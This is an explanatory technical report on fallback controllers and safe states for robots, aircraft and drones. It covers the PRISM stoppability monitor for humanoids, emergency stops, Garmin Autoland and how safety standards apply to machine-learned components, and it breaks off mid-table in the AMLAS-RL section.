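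Switching between controllers can make a machine unstable even if each controller is stable by itself. Suppose each handover jolts a robot and increases its deviation from its path by half, and either controller then halves the deviation every second. With one switch a second, the deviation is multiplied by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 with each switch, so it shrinks. With two switches a second, each controller has only half a second to reduce the deviation, which is therefore multiplied by 1.5 × 0.71 = 1.06 with each switch and more than triples in ten seconds.

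This is consistent with the proof, which assumes that the model describes everything that happens to the machine, including the jolts. ASTM therefore requires designers to prevent harmful transients during a switch and advises them to prevent frequent switching. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the learned controller can take over again only once the system is both safe and stable.

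A simple rule is to require a minimum time between switches, which for the robot would have to be at least 0.6 seconds. The rule should apply only to switches back to the learned controller. If the monitor had to wait 0.6 seconds before switching to the fallback controller, a cart moving at 2 m/s would travel another 1.2 metres towards the wall.

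## Machines that are not safe when switched off

The cart in the previous section can brake to a standstill in a few seconds, and it then stays safe even if its battery, sensors and computer all fail. A two-legged robot or an aircraft can also reach a state that needs no power, such as sitting on the floor or standing on a runway, but only if most of the machine keeps working until it gets there. The times below are rough figures for typical cases.

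| Machine | Nearest state that is safe without power | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm in its cell | At rest with the brakes closed | 0.35 seconds |
| Humanoid robot | Seated on the floor, or hanging in a harness | A few seconds to sit, minutes for a harness |
| Drone with four rotors, 100 metres up | On the ground | About a minute |
| Turboprop aircraft at 7,000 metres | On a runway with the engine off | 15 minutes or more |

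The longer the fallback has to run, the more likely it is to fail before it finishes. If the parts it depends on fail once in 10,000 hours, they will fail during 1 in 40,000 descents of 15 minutes, compared with about 1 in 100 million stops of the arm. IEC 61508 accepts safe states that exist only under continuous control, but the designer then has to keep that control running through the fault that made the safe state necessary.

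### What has to survive the fault

The average humanoid robot is 163 centimetres tall and weighs 66 kilograms, according to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group of the engineering association IEEE. Such a robot topples like an upside-down pendulum. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres up, its deviation from balance doubles about every √(0.9 ÷ 9.81) × ln 2 = 0.21 seconds.

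Suppose the computer that keeps the robot balanced freezes for half a second while the centre of mass is 2 centimetres out of place. By the time the computer recovers, the centre of mass is about 10 centimetres out of place, roughly at the edge of the feet, and the robot may be unable to avoid falling. A program that crashes and takes two seconds to restart would be a nuisance on the cart but would make the humanoid fall. The fallback therefore needs a second computer that is already running, with its own access to the joint sensors and the tilt sensor.

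A legged robot also needs power to stay upright. A second battery can cover the loss of the main one, but it has to take over within a few hundredths of a second and supply enough current for the leg motors. The motors are harder to duplicate. If a knee loses torque while the robot is standing on that leg, no software can hold the robot up, so the designer also has to plan for falls.

A falling humanoid of average size releases up to about 580 joules, and if it topples stiffly, its head hits the ground at about 7 metres per second. Prather and Keller warn that a falling robot could trap anyone or anything underneath, including pets, toddlers and elderly people. The fall also extends the danger zone, because someone standing 1.5 metres away may be beyond the reach of the robot's arms but still close enough to be hit by its head.

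### Emergency stops for humanoids

The emergency stop on a factory arm cuts the power. Cutting the power to a humanoid makes it collapse, which may injure whoever pressed the button, as Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* (2026) explains. According to Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, the fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop.

Agility Robotics has changed the stops on its two-legged warehouse robot Digit several times. The third generation's only functional safety feature was a remote emergency stop (Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*). A later version has a category 1 stop, which keeps the actuators powered until the robot can stop without falling (heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*). Digit also has a safety controller for functions at performance level d (Automation World's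 *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*).

That level would be more than enough for an arm, where the controller only has to cut the power. On a humanoid, the balancing software and leg motors must carry out the controller's command, so they are part of the safety function too. A timer that cuts the torque after one second, as on the ABB robot described earlier, would make a humanoid fall if it needed two seconds to sit down.

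Agility presented Digit 5 in September 2026. When a person is nearby, the robot can avoid them, stop or sit down, according to the company's description quoted in Tangermann (2026), *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*. techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* reports that a separate safety controller triggers these responses if someone comes too close. Digit 5 relies partly on AI to detect people. Customers will not get early access until the first half of 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how well these responses work in a busy warehouse.

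Sitting seems a better final state than standing, because a seated robot can lose power without toppling, but sitting down takes time. Digit 5 weighs 129 kilograms and is 1.81 metres tall, so it could hit someone about 1.8 metres away if it fell. If it needs 0.3 seconds to detect a person and 2 seconds to sit, someone walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 3.7 metres before it is seated. The robot therefore has to start responding when the person is still 5.5 metres away. If a worker comes round a corner 2 metres away, it cannot sit down in time, and the worker's safety depends on its staying upright.

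### The PRISM monitor

A robot that needs power to stop may also be in a position from which an attempt to stop would fail. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) present PRISM, a method for training a neural network to recognise such positions. They tested it on a Unitree G1, a humanoid a little over four feet tall, while the robot carried an object from a conveyor cart to another place and put it down.

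When the robot has to stop, a fallback controller moves it into a standing posture with both feet on the ground and its arms in a default position. This posture is only an intermediate safe state. According to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute, operators then attach the robot to a harness before they switch it off.

Let S be the set of states in which the robot is balanced, has not hit anything and keeps its joints within their limits. Let F be the part of S that counts as the final posture. The stoppability of a state x is the probability that a stop started there succeeds within a time limit T_max:

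V(x) = Pr(x_T ∈ F for some T ≤ T_max, and x_t ∈ S for all t from 0 to T | x₀ = x)

A state x is stoppable if V(x) ≥ α, where α is the confidence the designer requires. The stoppable states are a probabilistic version of the recoverable set. However, the recoverable set requires the machine to stay safe indefinitely, while this formula covers only the time until the robot reaches its posture, so a state can count as stoppable even if the robot topples a second later.

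V also depends on the fallback controller, which in this study is itself a trained model. It was trained without the task's surroundings, so it moves the arms to their default position even when a conveyor is in the way. As a result, in most failed stops the upper body hit something while the legs stood still. The danger was highest when the robot was picking up or putting down the object, and low while it walked. The study therefore mainly tests whether a network can predict arm collisions, and much less whether it can predict falls.

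Collecting thousands of failed stops on a real robot would wreck it, so Sun and colleagues used a simulated one. They put it into a recorded state, ran the fallback and labelled the state by whether the robot stopped successfully. Each run gives only a yes or no, but a network trained on many such labels can estimate the probability of a successful stop. If nine of ten similar states end in a successful stop, the best estimate for them is 0.9.

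Most states are easy to classify, so sampling them evenly wastes simulations. PRISM starts with three recorded runs of the task and trains a first version of the monitor on them. It then repeats four steps:

1. Record three more runs of the task.
2. Use a fixed set of labelled test states to find where the monitor's errors are largest.
3. Sample the new runs densely in those regions and sparsely elsewhere.
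4. Label the sampled states by simulated stops and retrain the monitor on all the data so far.

In simulation, the results were as follows.

| Sampling | Runs of the task | Labelled states | Stoppable states recognised | Unstoppable states recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, first version | 3 | 715 | 93.8% | 70.0% |
| PRISM, after 17 rounds | 54 | 7,339 | 94.3% | 87.9% |
| Even sampling | 30 | 7,212 | 96.4% | 78.3% |
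| Even sampling | 54 | 12,564 | 94.8% | 89.2% |

PRISM came close to the best result with 42 per cent fewer labelled states. With about the same number of states as the smaller evenly sampled set, it recognised almost 10 percentage points more of the unstoppable ones. However, it drew its states from 54 runs instead of 30, and more varied data would probably help any method. PRISM was not compared with even but sparser sampling of all 54 runs, which would show how much of the gain comes from choosing the states well.

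The monitor still worked well when Sun and colleagues changed the damping and control settings of the joints, but not when they increased the simulated floor's friction. It then recognised only 74.7 per cent of the unstoppable states, down from 88.8 per cent. They explain that feet which normally slip a little now stick, so the robot's momentum tips it over when it stops abruptly. The monitor had not learned to recognise this kind of failure, which might happen to a real robot on a rubber mat.

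In the test on the real robot, the monitor classified states from five runs it had not seen in training. It recognised 94.1 per cent of the unstoppable states but only 70.0 per cent of the stoppable ones. Sampling the same number of runs evenly reached 93.3 and 77.3 per cent, so here PRISM may have been more cautious rather than better at telling the two apart. The correct answers again came from simulated stops that started from states recorded on the real robot, so the 94.1 per cent measures agreement with the simulator, not with real stops.

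Another problem is that the proposed monitor triggers the fallback only when its estimate of V drops below α. This works if V falls gradually and α is high, because the stop then begins while it is still likely to succeed. But when an arm reaches over a conveyor, V can drop from nearly 1 to nearly 0 within a few centimetres, so the monitor would start the stop when, by its estimate, the stop is likely to fail.

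Triggering the fallback earlier would not help much, since nearly 30 per cent of the states in the normal task were unstoppable. A robot that always stopped at the edge of this region would never pick anything up. Changing the fallback would be better, for example by having the robot withdraw its arm the way it came before it straightens up. For future work, Sun and colleagues suggest a similar recovery movement that first brings the robot back to a stoppable state. For now, PRISM is a tool for warning a human operator, and it could also show engineers which parts of a task need a better stop.

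### Whether PRISM meets SIL 2

Sun and colleagues claim that a monitor that recognises more than 99 per cent of unstoppable states satisfies the risk-reduction requirements of SIL 2. Their evidence is a simulation in which they varied the monitor's threshold.

| Threshold | Stoppable states recognised | Unstoppable states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 62.05% | 99.38% |
| 0.53 | 93.58% | 94.05% |
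| 0.57 | 98.86% | 81.52% |

In this test, a lower threshold makes the monitor more cautious, the reverse of the definition above, so the network apparently outputs a score for danger. The results change sharply between thresholds of 0.47 and 0.57, which means most scores lie close together. A threshold of 0.47 therefore can't be read as a 47 per cent probability.

At the most cautious setting, the monitor misses 0.62 per cent of unstoppable states. The claim presumably comes from this figure, because a failure probability of 0.0062 on demand lies in the SIL 2 band for low-demand functions. But the monitor also flags 38 per cent of the states in which the robot could have stopped safely. In a run of 7,500 steps, it would raise about 2,000 false alarms, and few factories would keep a robot running with that many.

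The low-demand band is also the wrong one for a robot that works near people all day and faces far more than one demand a year. Suppose the robot has to make an emergency stop once in 100 hours, at a random moment, and is in an unstoppable state 30 per cent of the time. The rate of stops in a state that the monitor wrongly considers safe is then

0.01 × 0.3 × 0.0062 = 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

SIL 2 permits at most 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour in this mode, so the monitor's failure rate alone would be nearly 19 times the limit. To meet the limit, the monitor would have to recognise about 99.97 per cent of unstoppable states, and that would leave no allowance for dangerous failures in the rest of the system.

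A safety integrity level (SIL) covers the whole safety function, which here includes the three cameras that track the robot's position, the computer, the fallback controller, the leg motors and the battery. The study assumes that the fallback controller works well when nothing is in the robot's way, but gives no failure rate for the controller. A SIL also sets requirements for architecture, software and working methods, which an accuracy figure cannot meet.

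Even as a measurement, the 99.38 per cent is weak evidence for the claim. A tester would need about 300 independent stops without a miss to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure probability is below 1 per cent. Thousands of neighbouring states from a few dozen simulated runs are not independent, and neither are the states from five runs on the real robot. On the real robot, the monitor missed 5.9 per cent of the unstoppable states, which, taken at face value, would be in the SIL 1 band for low demand. So the claim does not hold, although the method may still be useful in a system that does not rely on it for safety.

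### The draft standard for balancing robots

No international standard currently covers what a humanoid robot's emergency stop should do. BSI's *ISO/NP 25785-1 Robotics*, the original proposal for such a standard, notes that the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot that moves around, and the standard for service robots does not apply to industry. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, also found that key safety standards are not adapting as fast as the technology.

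The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial robots with "actively controlled stability". ISO uses this term for robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These robots may have two legs, four legs or wheels. The standard will apply only in workplaces closed to the public, so it will not cover a humanoid in a home or a shop. It will also exclude robots that a person steers continuously by remote control.

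The project won approval in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it, Carole Franklin of the American trade association A3 said in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. She expects publication around May 2028. By June 2026, the text had become a committee draft, on which national standards bodies can comment. According to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, it was still under committee review in September, and ISO's member countries will then vote on it. A parallel European project for the ISO standard began in January 2026.

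ISO has published the scope of the draft but not its requirements for stops or falls. Franklin says the standard has to consider a new hazard, falls after a loss of power. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that the aim is to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them.

This makes sense while designs differ so much, since a rule that every robot must sit down would be useless for one that balances on two wheels. But a requirement to "stop safely" would leave the hardest questions unanswered. A useful standard would at least make manufacturers state how long the robot can hold its safe state on the remaining power, which positions it can reach that state from, and how much space people need to keep clear in case it falls.

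### Automatic landing

An aeroplane has more time than a humanoid because it can glide for a while without an engine, but a person or system still has to steer it to a suitable place to land. Garmin Autoland, which US authorities first approved in 2020, does this for small aircraft when the pilot can't. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot stops responding.

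The system chooses an airport by comparing factors such as distance, weather, terrain, runway length and remaining fuel. It flies there, announces the emergency by radio, lowers the landing gear and lands. It then brakes and switches off the engine, which leaves the aircraft in a state that is safe without power. Until then, the system needs electricity, satellite navigation, working control surfaces and an engine whose thrust it can adjust.

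Autoland follows rules that engineers wrote, rather than learned ones, and they could test each rule against a fixed specification. Its task suits this approach because runways and mountains are in a database and controllers can keep other aircraft away, whereas a robotaxi looking for a place to stop has neither advantage.

Garmin says Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A King Air turboprop with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado, and Autoland landed it safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. Early news reports said a pilot had lost consciousness, because the system's automatic radio message announced that the pilot was incapacitated.

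The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, gave a different account. Both pilots had put on oxygen masks and remained conscious. Autoland had started by itself when cabin pressure fell, and the pilots chose to leave it on because they were flying among clouds, ice and mountains and did not know why the pressure had dropped. The landing is good evidence that Autoland can fly a whole emergency approach in bad conditions. But two pilots were watching and could have taken over, so it was an easier test than the early reports suggested.

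The case also shows that a system can send a false report when its trigger relies on inference. Low cabin pressure can make pilots faint within minutes, so starting the system was sensible, but its message to air traffic control was wrong. The error did no harm on this occasion, since controllers would have cleared the way in either case.

Autoland can't deal with every fault, because it relies on much of the aircraft. For example, it can't fly a powered approach if a single-engine aircraft loses its engine. Garmin has a separate function for this, which steers the aircraft towards a runway within gliding range but leaves the landing to the pilot. Some small aircraft carry a parachute for the whole airframe, which works without an engine or a computer once a rocket has pulled it out. Descending under the parachute is as close to a passive safe state as an aeroplane in flight can get, although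 nobody can control where the aircraft lands.

### Drones that lose their radio link

Most small drones have four or more rotors and no wings to glide on. When such a drone loses the radio link to its pilot, it still has power, sensors and a working computer, so it can respond in several ways. The operator normally selects the response before the flight.

| Response | What must still work | Main danger |
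|---|---|---|
| Hover and wait | Motors, battery, position sensing | The battery runs down and the link stays lost |
| Return to the starting point | The same, and a clear route | Obstacles and headwind |
| Land on the spot | Motors and height sensing | People, traffic or water below |
| Cut the motors | Only the cut-off circuit | Whatever the drone falls on |

Drones usually return using software that follows fixed rules, though some use trained models to avoid obstacles on the way back.

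Hovering allows time for the link to the pilot to recover but uses energy that the drone may need later. Suppose a drone is 2 kilometres from its pilot, draws 250 watts and has 20 watt-hours left, which is enough for 288 seconds. At 10 m/s, it needs 200 seconds to return, so it can wait for at most 88 seconds. With a headwind of 4 m/s, the return takes 333 seconds, and the drone will run out of energy on the way even if it leaves at once. In that case, the software should land the drone while it can still choose where.

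A drone falls when its motors are cut. A 2-kilogram drone that drops from 60 metres hits the ground after 3.5 seconds at up to 34 m/s, with about twice the energy of the falling humanoid. If it was flying at 15 m/s, it may land more than 50 metres further on. Cutting the motors makes sense only when continued flight would be worse, for instance if the drone no longer responds to its own computer and is heading for an airport. The cut-off therefore needs its own circuit, and the operator needs an empty area underneath.

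No single failsafe setting is right for every flight. Many drones climb to a preset height before they return, so that they clear trees and buildings, but a drone inspecting the underside of a bridge would hit the deck if it climbed. If it landed or hovered until its battery ran out, it would sink in the river. That may well be the safest outcome for people, provided there are no boats below, but the operator has to decide that before take-off.

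Radio interference, such as from a jammer, can block a drone's satellite navigation and control link at the same time. The drone then can't determine its position or return, and it drifts with the wind while hovering unless a camera helps it hold its position. An operator who relies on the return function is assuming that the two signals won't fail together.

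## Certifying and verifying systems with learned components

A drone may land itself when its radio link fails, and a humanoid may sit down before it loses power, but these manoeuvres protect people only if the equipment that carries them out works. Before such a machine operates near people, somebody has to show that the manoeuvre will succeed often enough. The standards explain how to show this for relays and hand-written code, but they give much less guidance when a trained model has to detect the person, choose the stopping place or keep the robot upright during the manoeuvre.

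### What IEC 61508 allows

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions artificial intelligence in one row of a table of software techniques, as a way to correct faults in a running system. The standard makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1 and advises against it at SIL 2 and above. A designer may still use the technique at those levels after recording the reasons and agreeing them with the assessor.

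A network that recognises hands does not fall under that row, but the rest of the standard is a bigger obstacle. It calls for engineers to specify what the software must do, divide it into modules, review each module and trace the tests back to requirements. A reviewer could read all ten million weights of a network without finding out whether it will detect a hand in a dark glove.

The third edition sorts such software into three "software technology classes". Under the draft scope of Part 1, the standard applies to class I, and to class II only together with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, a separate technical specification. It does not extend to class III. In the draft scope of Part 3, on software, IEC says the part applies to class I, but lists classes II and III without saying whether it applies to them.

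The foreword to Part 3 limits all requirements on AI to references to outside guidance (IEC, 2025). The third edition therefore helps a designer decide whether a learned component is within its scope, but doesn't explain how to build one.

The draft also allows hardware to be assigned a safety integrity level (SIL), whatever the class of the software it runs. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully advertise a SIL 3 computer for a class III network, and the buyer would still not know how often the network fails to detect a hand.

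Sources disagree about whether the third edition is already out. A catalogue entry for the European version of IEC's Part 3 gives a publication date of 14 September 2026 but also marks the document as unpublished. The 61508 Association forecasts publication in early 2027, but its page is out of date, because it gives early 2026 as the date for a draft that IEC had already circulated in February 2025.

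IEC registered the final text of Part 3 on 1 June 2026. Part 1 was still in development when voting on it closed. The September date was presumably a planned one, and the 2010 edition remains valid.

TS 22440 is further behind. Comments on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026, and no part appears to have been published. If the third edition appears on schedule, it may refer engineers to requirements that aren't yet available.

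### Three uses and three classes

The classes come from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a January 2024 technical report that also describes the switching and supervision patterns. It distinguishes three uses of AI, and the robot cell could contain all three.

| Use of AI | Example | What the designer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a safety function | A vision model detects a worker's hand and stops the arm | The model is dependable enough for the function |
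| In a machine that a non-AI safety function protects | A network chooses the grasps, and a light curtain stops the arm | The stop works whatever the network commands |
| As a tool for designing a safety function | A language model drafts code for the safety controller | The finished code is correct, whoever or whatever wrote it |

The uses are harder to separate than they appear in the table. In the second row, the network is outside the safety function but can still affect how often that function has to act. For example, a learned controller can keep triggering its fallback. TR 5469 distinguishes this indirect influence from designs in which the AI cannot affect the safety function at all.

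A component's class depends on how far existing methods can show that it is safe. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and check with existing functional safety standards. In class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify further methods that provide the missing evidence. In class III, no known set of methods is sufficient.

A three-coefficient formula fitted by computer to brake-temperature data would probably be class I, since an engineer can calculate its output over the whole range of inputs. A small network that estimates a cart's stopping distance from its speed, load and brake temperature might be class II. A large model that controls a household robot from camera images and spoken instructions is, for now, a clear candidate for class III. Classification requires judgement about the task as well as the technique, so two assessors may classify the same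 network differently.

TS 22440 is supposed to turn this scheme into requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards institute DIN, Part 1 will cover processes, methods and architectures for all three uses, and designers will apply it together with the functional safety standard for their sector. BSI adds that it covers every type of AI unless stated otherwise, with specific details on machine learning. The hard part will be setting evidence requirements for class II that are specific enough to exclude some networks but not so strict that nothing qualifies.

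### Road vehicles and machinery in the EU

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for vehicle functions that use AI. It covers a model's safety requirements, data, testing, and monitoring in service, and the argument that ties these together. It focuses on outputs that aren't good enough for the situation, whether or not anything has broken.

A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a preliminary document with less formal agreement behind it than a full standard. ISO has begun to reorganise this one. *ISO IEC ITU coordination* (ISO/IEC/ITU, 2026), a list of new proposals, includes separate entries dated 10 February 2026 for a part on definitions and concepts and a part on general requirements. Both were at the earliest stage.

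The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. It requires a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state, to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". When such a system is built into a machine, the requirement covers only that system. The manufacturer can't certify these products alone, even by following a standard.

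The network that picks castings in the fenced cell does not ensure a safety function, so this requirement does not apply to it. It might apply to the vision model that stops an arm at a shared workbench, but the scope of "self-evolving" is unclear. The word could cover only models that keep learning after delivery, or it could also include models whose behaviour developed through training and that the manufacturer then froze. The broader reading makes more sense for safety, because a frozen model can fail to detect a hand as easily as one that is still learning.

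The regulation also restricts what a machine may learn. The manufacturer's risk assessment has to set the limits of the safety functions, and the machine must not change its own settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. This rules out a light curtain that gradually learns to ignore a worker who interrupts it too often. But the regulation doesn't specify how many missed hands are acceptable, so the notified body will need standards, and the relevant ones are still drafts or don't cover AI.

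### Why a learned model is hard to verify

For ordinary software, IEC 61508 relies on prescribed working methods instead of a measured failure rate. Under the draft of Part 1, a designer can claim the target failure rate for a safety function if the design meets all the standard's requirements. Assessors accept a careful process in place of a measurement because such processes have a long record of producing software with few dangerous faults. Learned models have no comparable record and don't fit the process.

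Much of the certification process depends on a complete specification. Suppose a robot arm shares a workbench with a worker, and a vision model has to stop the arm when a hand comes near. An engineer can write "detect every hand" but then has to decide whether that includes a prosthetic hand, a hand behind bubble wrap, or a sleeve with the fingers pulled back inside. The labelled training pictures cover only some of these cases. A test can show that the model agrees with the labels, but not that the labels cover every hand that will appear on the bench.

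The designer can make this easier by changing the trigger so that the arm moves only while the camera shows an empty bench and known tools, and stops for anything else. Those conditions are easier to specify than a hand, but they cause many more stops, so this trigger suits only a safe state that the arm can enter hundreds of times a day without harm. It does not help with a gripper that should open on a hand and stay closed on a casting, because "anything else" includes both.

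Even a good specification and a good test apply only to the conditions the developer sampled. Suppose a driverless cart learned to recognise people from pictures taken in a warehouse in summer. It misses 1 in 10,000 people who look like those in the pictures, and 1 in 10 of those who don't. In summer, 0.1 per cent of the people it meets look unfamiliar, so it misses about 1 in 5,000 overall. In January, workers wear hooded parkas, and fog drifts in through the loading door. If 5 per cent of people now look unfamiliar, the cart misses about 1 in 200, although the model has not changed.

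An anomaly detector may flag the fog, but the machine still needs a way to stop that works in fog. A car heading for the shoulder has to recognise traffic coming from behind, using a model that has just proved unreliable, so stopping in the lane may be less risky. Testing the shoulder manoeuvre in clear weather provides little evidence that it is safe, because the car will mostly need it in bad conditions.

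Retraining a system to fix one fault can also introduce another. Suppose a hand detector keeps stopping the arm because of reflective tape on a worker's jacket. The developers add 5,000 pictures of tape and retrain it. The false alarms disappear, and the detector still misses 40 of 10,000 test hands, but not the same 40. It now misses hands that hold a shiny spanner, which the old version always caught. With ordinary software, an engineer can often show that a change to one module doesn't affect the others. But retraining may shift every weight in a network, so evidence about the old version doesn't automatically apply to the new one.

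If a learned controller also performs the stop, retraining it can change which safe states the machine can reach. For example, the PRISM monitor's labels for stoppable positions applied to one particular fallback controller. Developers would be wise to freeze the fallback controller and its monitor while they improve the main controller, which the Simplex proof permits. A safe state that requires no learned component, such as an arm stopped by its brakes, is better still.

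Hazards can also arise when every component works as designed. For example, an automated cart may approach a forklift parked in an aisle with its forks raised to chest height. The cart's laser scanner measures 20 centimetres above the floor, where the way is clear, and its vision model detects the thin steel edges of the forks only within 1.5 metres. Hardware failure rates do not account for this hazard, and no alarm sends the cart to its safe state.

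The designer therefore has to make normal driving safe enough without an alarm. If the cart has a delay of 0.3 seconds and brakes that slow it by 1 m/s every second, it can stop within 1.5 metres from speeds up to about 1.4 m/s. This calculation is easy once somebody has thought of the forks. ISO 21448 requires developers to search for such situations, but nobody can prove that the search has found them all.

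### How many failure-free tests are enough

If the process can't support the claim, a developer might try to measure the failure rate instead. Suppose a safety function fails with probability p at each demand, and the demands are independent. The probability that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To reject a failure probability of p with 95 per cent confidence, the developer needs enough tests to bring this below 5 per cent:

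(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

For a failure probability of 1 in 100, the exact result is 299 tests, or about 300. For a function with a dangerous failure rate of λ per hour, the probability of no dangerous failure in T hours is e^(−λT), and the same reasoning gives T ≈ 3 ÷ λ. Showing that a function meets a limit of 1 in 10 million per hour therefore takes about 30 million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 3,400 years.

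| Level | Upper limit, dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One machine | 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 years | 125 days |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 years | 34 years |

Part 7 of the 2010 edition uses the same arithmetic for existing software with a long service record. Based on the last column, the approach looks feasible for a large fleet at the lower levels, but the requirements are strict. All the machines have to run the same version in the conditions in which customers will use it, and somebody has to notice every failure. A failure to detect a hand counts even if it does no harm, and such a failure may go unreported.

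Even a good system will often fail such a test. A function that just meets the limit, failing on average once in 10 million hours, has only a 5 per cent chance of running for 30 million hours without a failure. For a 90 per cent chance, its failure rate must be almost 30 times lower than the limit. After one failure, the developer needs about 47 million hours in total instead of 30 million to support the same claim, assuming the function stays unchanged. If the developer retrains the model to correct the failure, the count restarts from zero.

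This makes it hard to support safety claims for systems that are updated often. A fleet of 1,000 robots that receives a new model every week collects 168,000 hours with each version. Even with no failures, those hours support a claim of no better than 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, which does not meet even SIL 1. The developer can carry over some confidence from older versions but has to justify doing so, and the shiny spanner example shows how that justification can go wrong.

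Testing is much easier for functions that rarely have to act. Low-demand SIL 1 requires 30 failure-free demands and SIL 2 requires 300, which is feasible on a test track. But the tests have to resemble real demands. For example, 300 stops from walking speed on a dry floor do not show how a robot stops on a wet floor while carrying a casting.

### What simulation can add

A simulator can run thousands of copies of a machine at once, faster than real time and without injuring anyone. Ten thousand copies running at ten times normal speed collect 30 million hours of operation in 300 hours, or 12.5 days. But those hours show only how the machine behaves in the simulated world. If the simulator has no raised forks, the cart will never hit them, however long the simulation runs. PRISM's trouble with a higher-friction floor shows that one wrong physical parameter can matter.

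Developers can also avoid simulating millions of uneventful hours. Importance sampling makes rare, dangerous conditions common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. If f(x) is the real probability of a situation x, and q(x) its probability in the simulation, each failure counts with the weight f(x) ÷ q(x):

estimated failure probability = (1 ÷ n) × Σ f(xᵢ) ÷ q(xᵢ), summed over the failures in n runs

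Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van on 1 drive in 10,000, and the simulator puts one into every second drive. Each such drive has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002. If 10,000 simulated drives produce 10 collisions, all with these pedestrians, the estimate is 10 × 0.0002 ÷ 10,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁷ collisions per drive. Ordinary simulation would need about 50 million drives to produce 10 collisions.

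The method saves a great deal of computing, but the estimate is only as accurate as f. If pedestrians actually step out on 1 drive in 1,000, the true figure is ten times higher. Oversampling the wrong danger is a worse mistake. If most collisions involve children on scooters, whom the simulator almost never generates, the developer gets a low estimate with a misleadingly narrow margin of error.

Simulation is therefore better evidence that a system is unsafe than that it is safe, at least at the failure rates that matter here. A collision in a realistic simulation is a reason to fix the design, but a run without collisions is evidence of safety only to the extent that the simulator matches reality, which the developer has to check with real tests. Simulation is also useful for comparing versions. Running the old and new hand detectors on the same simulated scenes would have a fair chance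 of revealing the problem with the spanner.

### Proofs about small networks

A proof can cover more than tests can, because it applies to every input in a range. Formal verification of a network uses mathematics to show that no input in a stated range produces a forbidden output. Consider a tiny network that sets a cart's acceleration u from its speed v and its distance d to a wall:

u = 1 − 2 × max(0, v − 0.25d)

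The engineer wants to prove that the network commands braking of at least 1 m/s² whenever the cart is between 1 and 2 metres from the wall and moving at 1.5 to 2 m/s. The smallest possible value of v − 0.25d in that range is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. The maximum function leaves it unchanged, so u is at most 1 − 2 × 1 = −1. This one calculation covers all of the infinitely many combinations of speed and distance in the range.

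Real networks have many such units, each of which either passes its input on or outputs zero. An exact check may have to consider both cases for every unit, or 2³⁰⁰ combinations for 300 units. Researchers have still proved useful properties of experimental aircraft collision-avoidance networks of that size, because good algorithms rule out most combinations early. Faster methods track only the range of values in each layer. They can handle larger networks, but the ranges tend to widen from layer to layer until the proof fails even for a network that behaves correctly.

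Besides size, proofs are limited by the need to write the property as a formula, which an engineer can do for "brake when the wall is near" but not for "this picture contains a hand". For an image network, a proof can show that small changes in brightness won't alter the answer for one particular picture, which is useful but doesn't cover the next picture. A proof that the cart's controller commands braking also doesn't show that the brakes work, or that 1 m/s² is enough. At 2 m/s, the cart would need 2 metres to stop at that rate, so it would hit a wall 1 metre away.

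Formal verification is therefore most useful for small controllers and monitors that work with measured quantities such as speed and distance. A designer who wants a proof has reason to choose a safe state that such a controller can reach. For example, "stop within 2 metres on the current path" can be written as a formula, but "stop where the car will not obstruct an ambulance" would be very hard to formalise.

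### Assurance cases and AMLAS-RL

None of these methods is enough alone, so developers combine them in an assurance case, such as a safety case. An assurance case divides a claim such as "the vehicle is acceptably safe" into smaller claims until there is evidence for each one.

AMLAS, a method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021, guides developers through building a safety argument for models that learn from labelled examples. AMLAS-RL, published in 2025, adapts the method to reinforcement learning, in which a controller tries actions and receives rewards or penalties for the results. Such a controller generates its own experience, usually in a simulator, rather than learning from a fixed set of labelled data that developers can inspect. The safety argument therefore also has to cover the simulator and the reward.

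The worked example in AMLAS-RL is a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a target without colliding with anything. The table goes through the six stages of AMLAS for such a vehicle, using invented figures.

| Stage | Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
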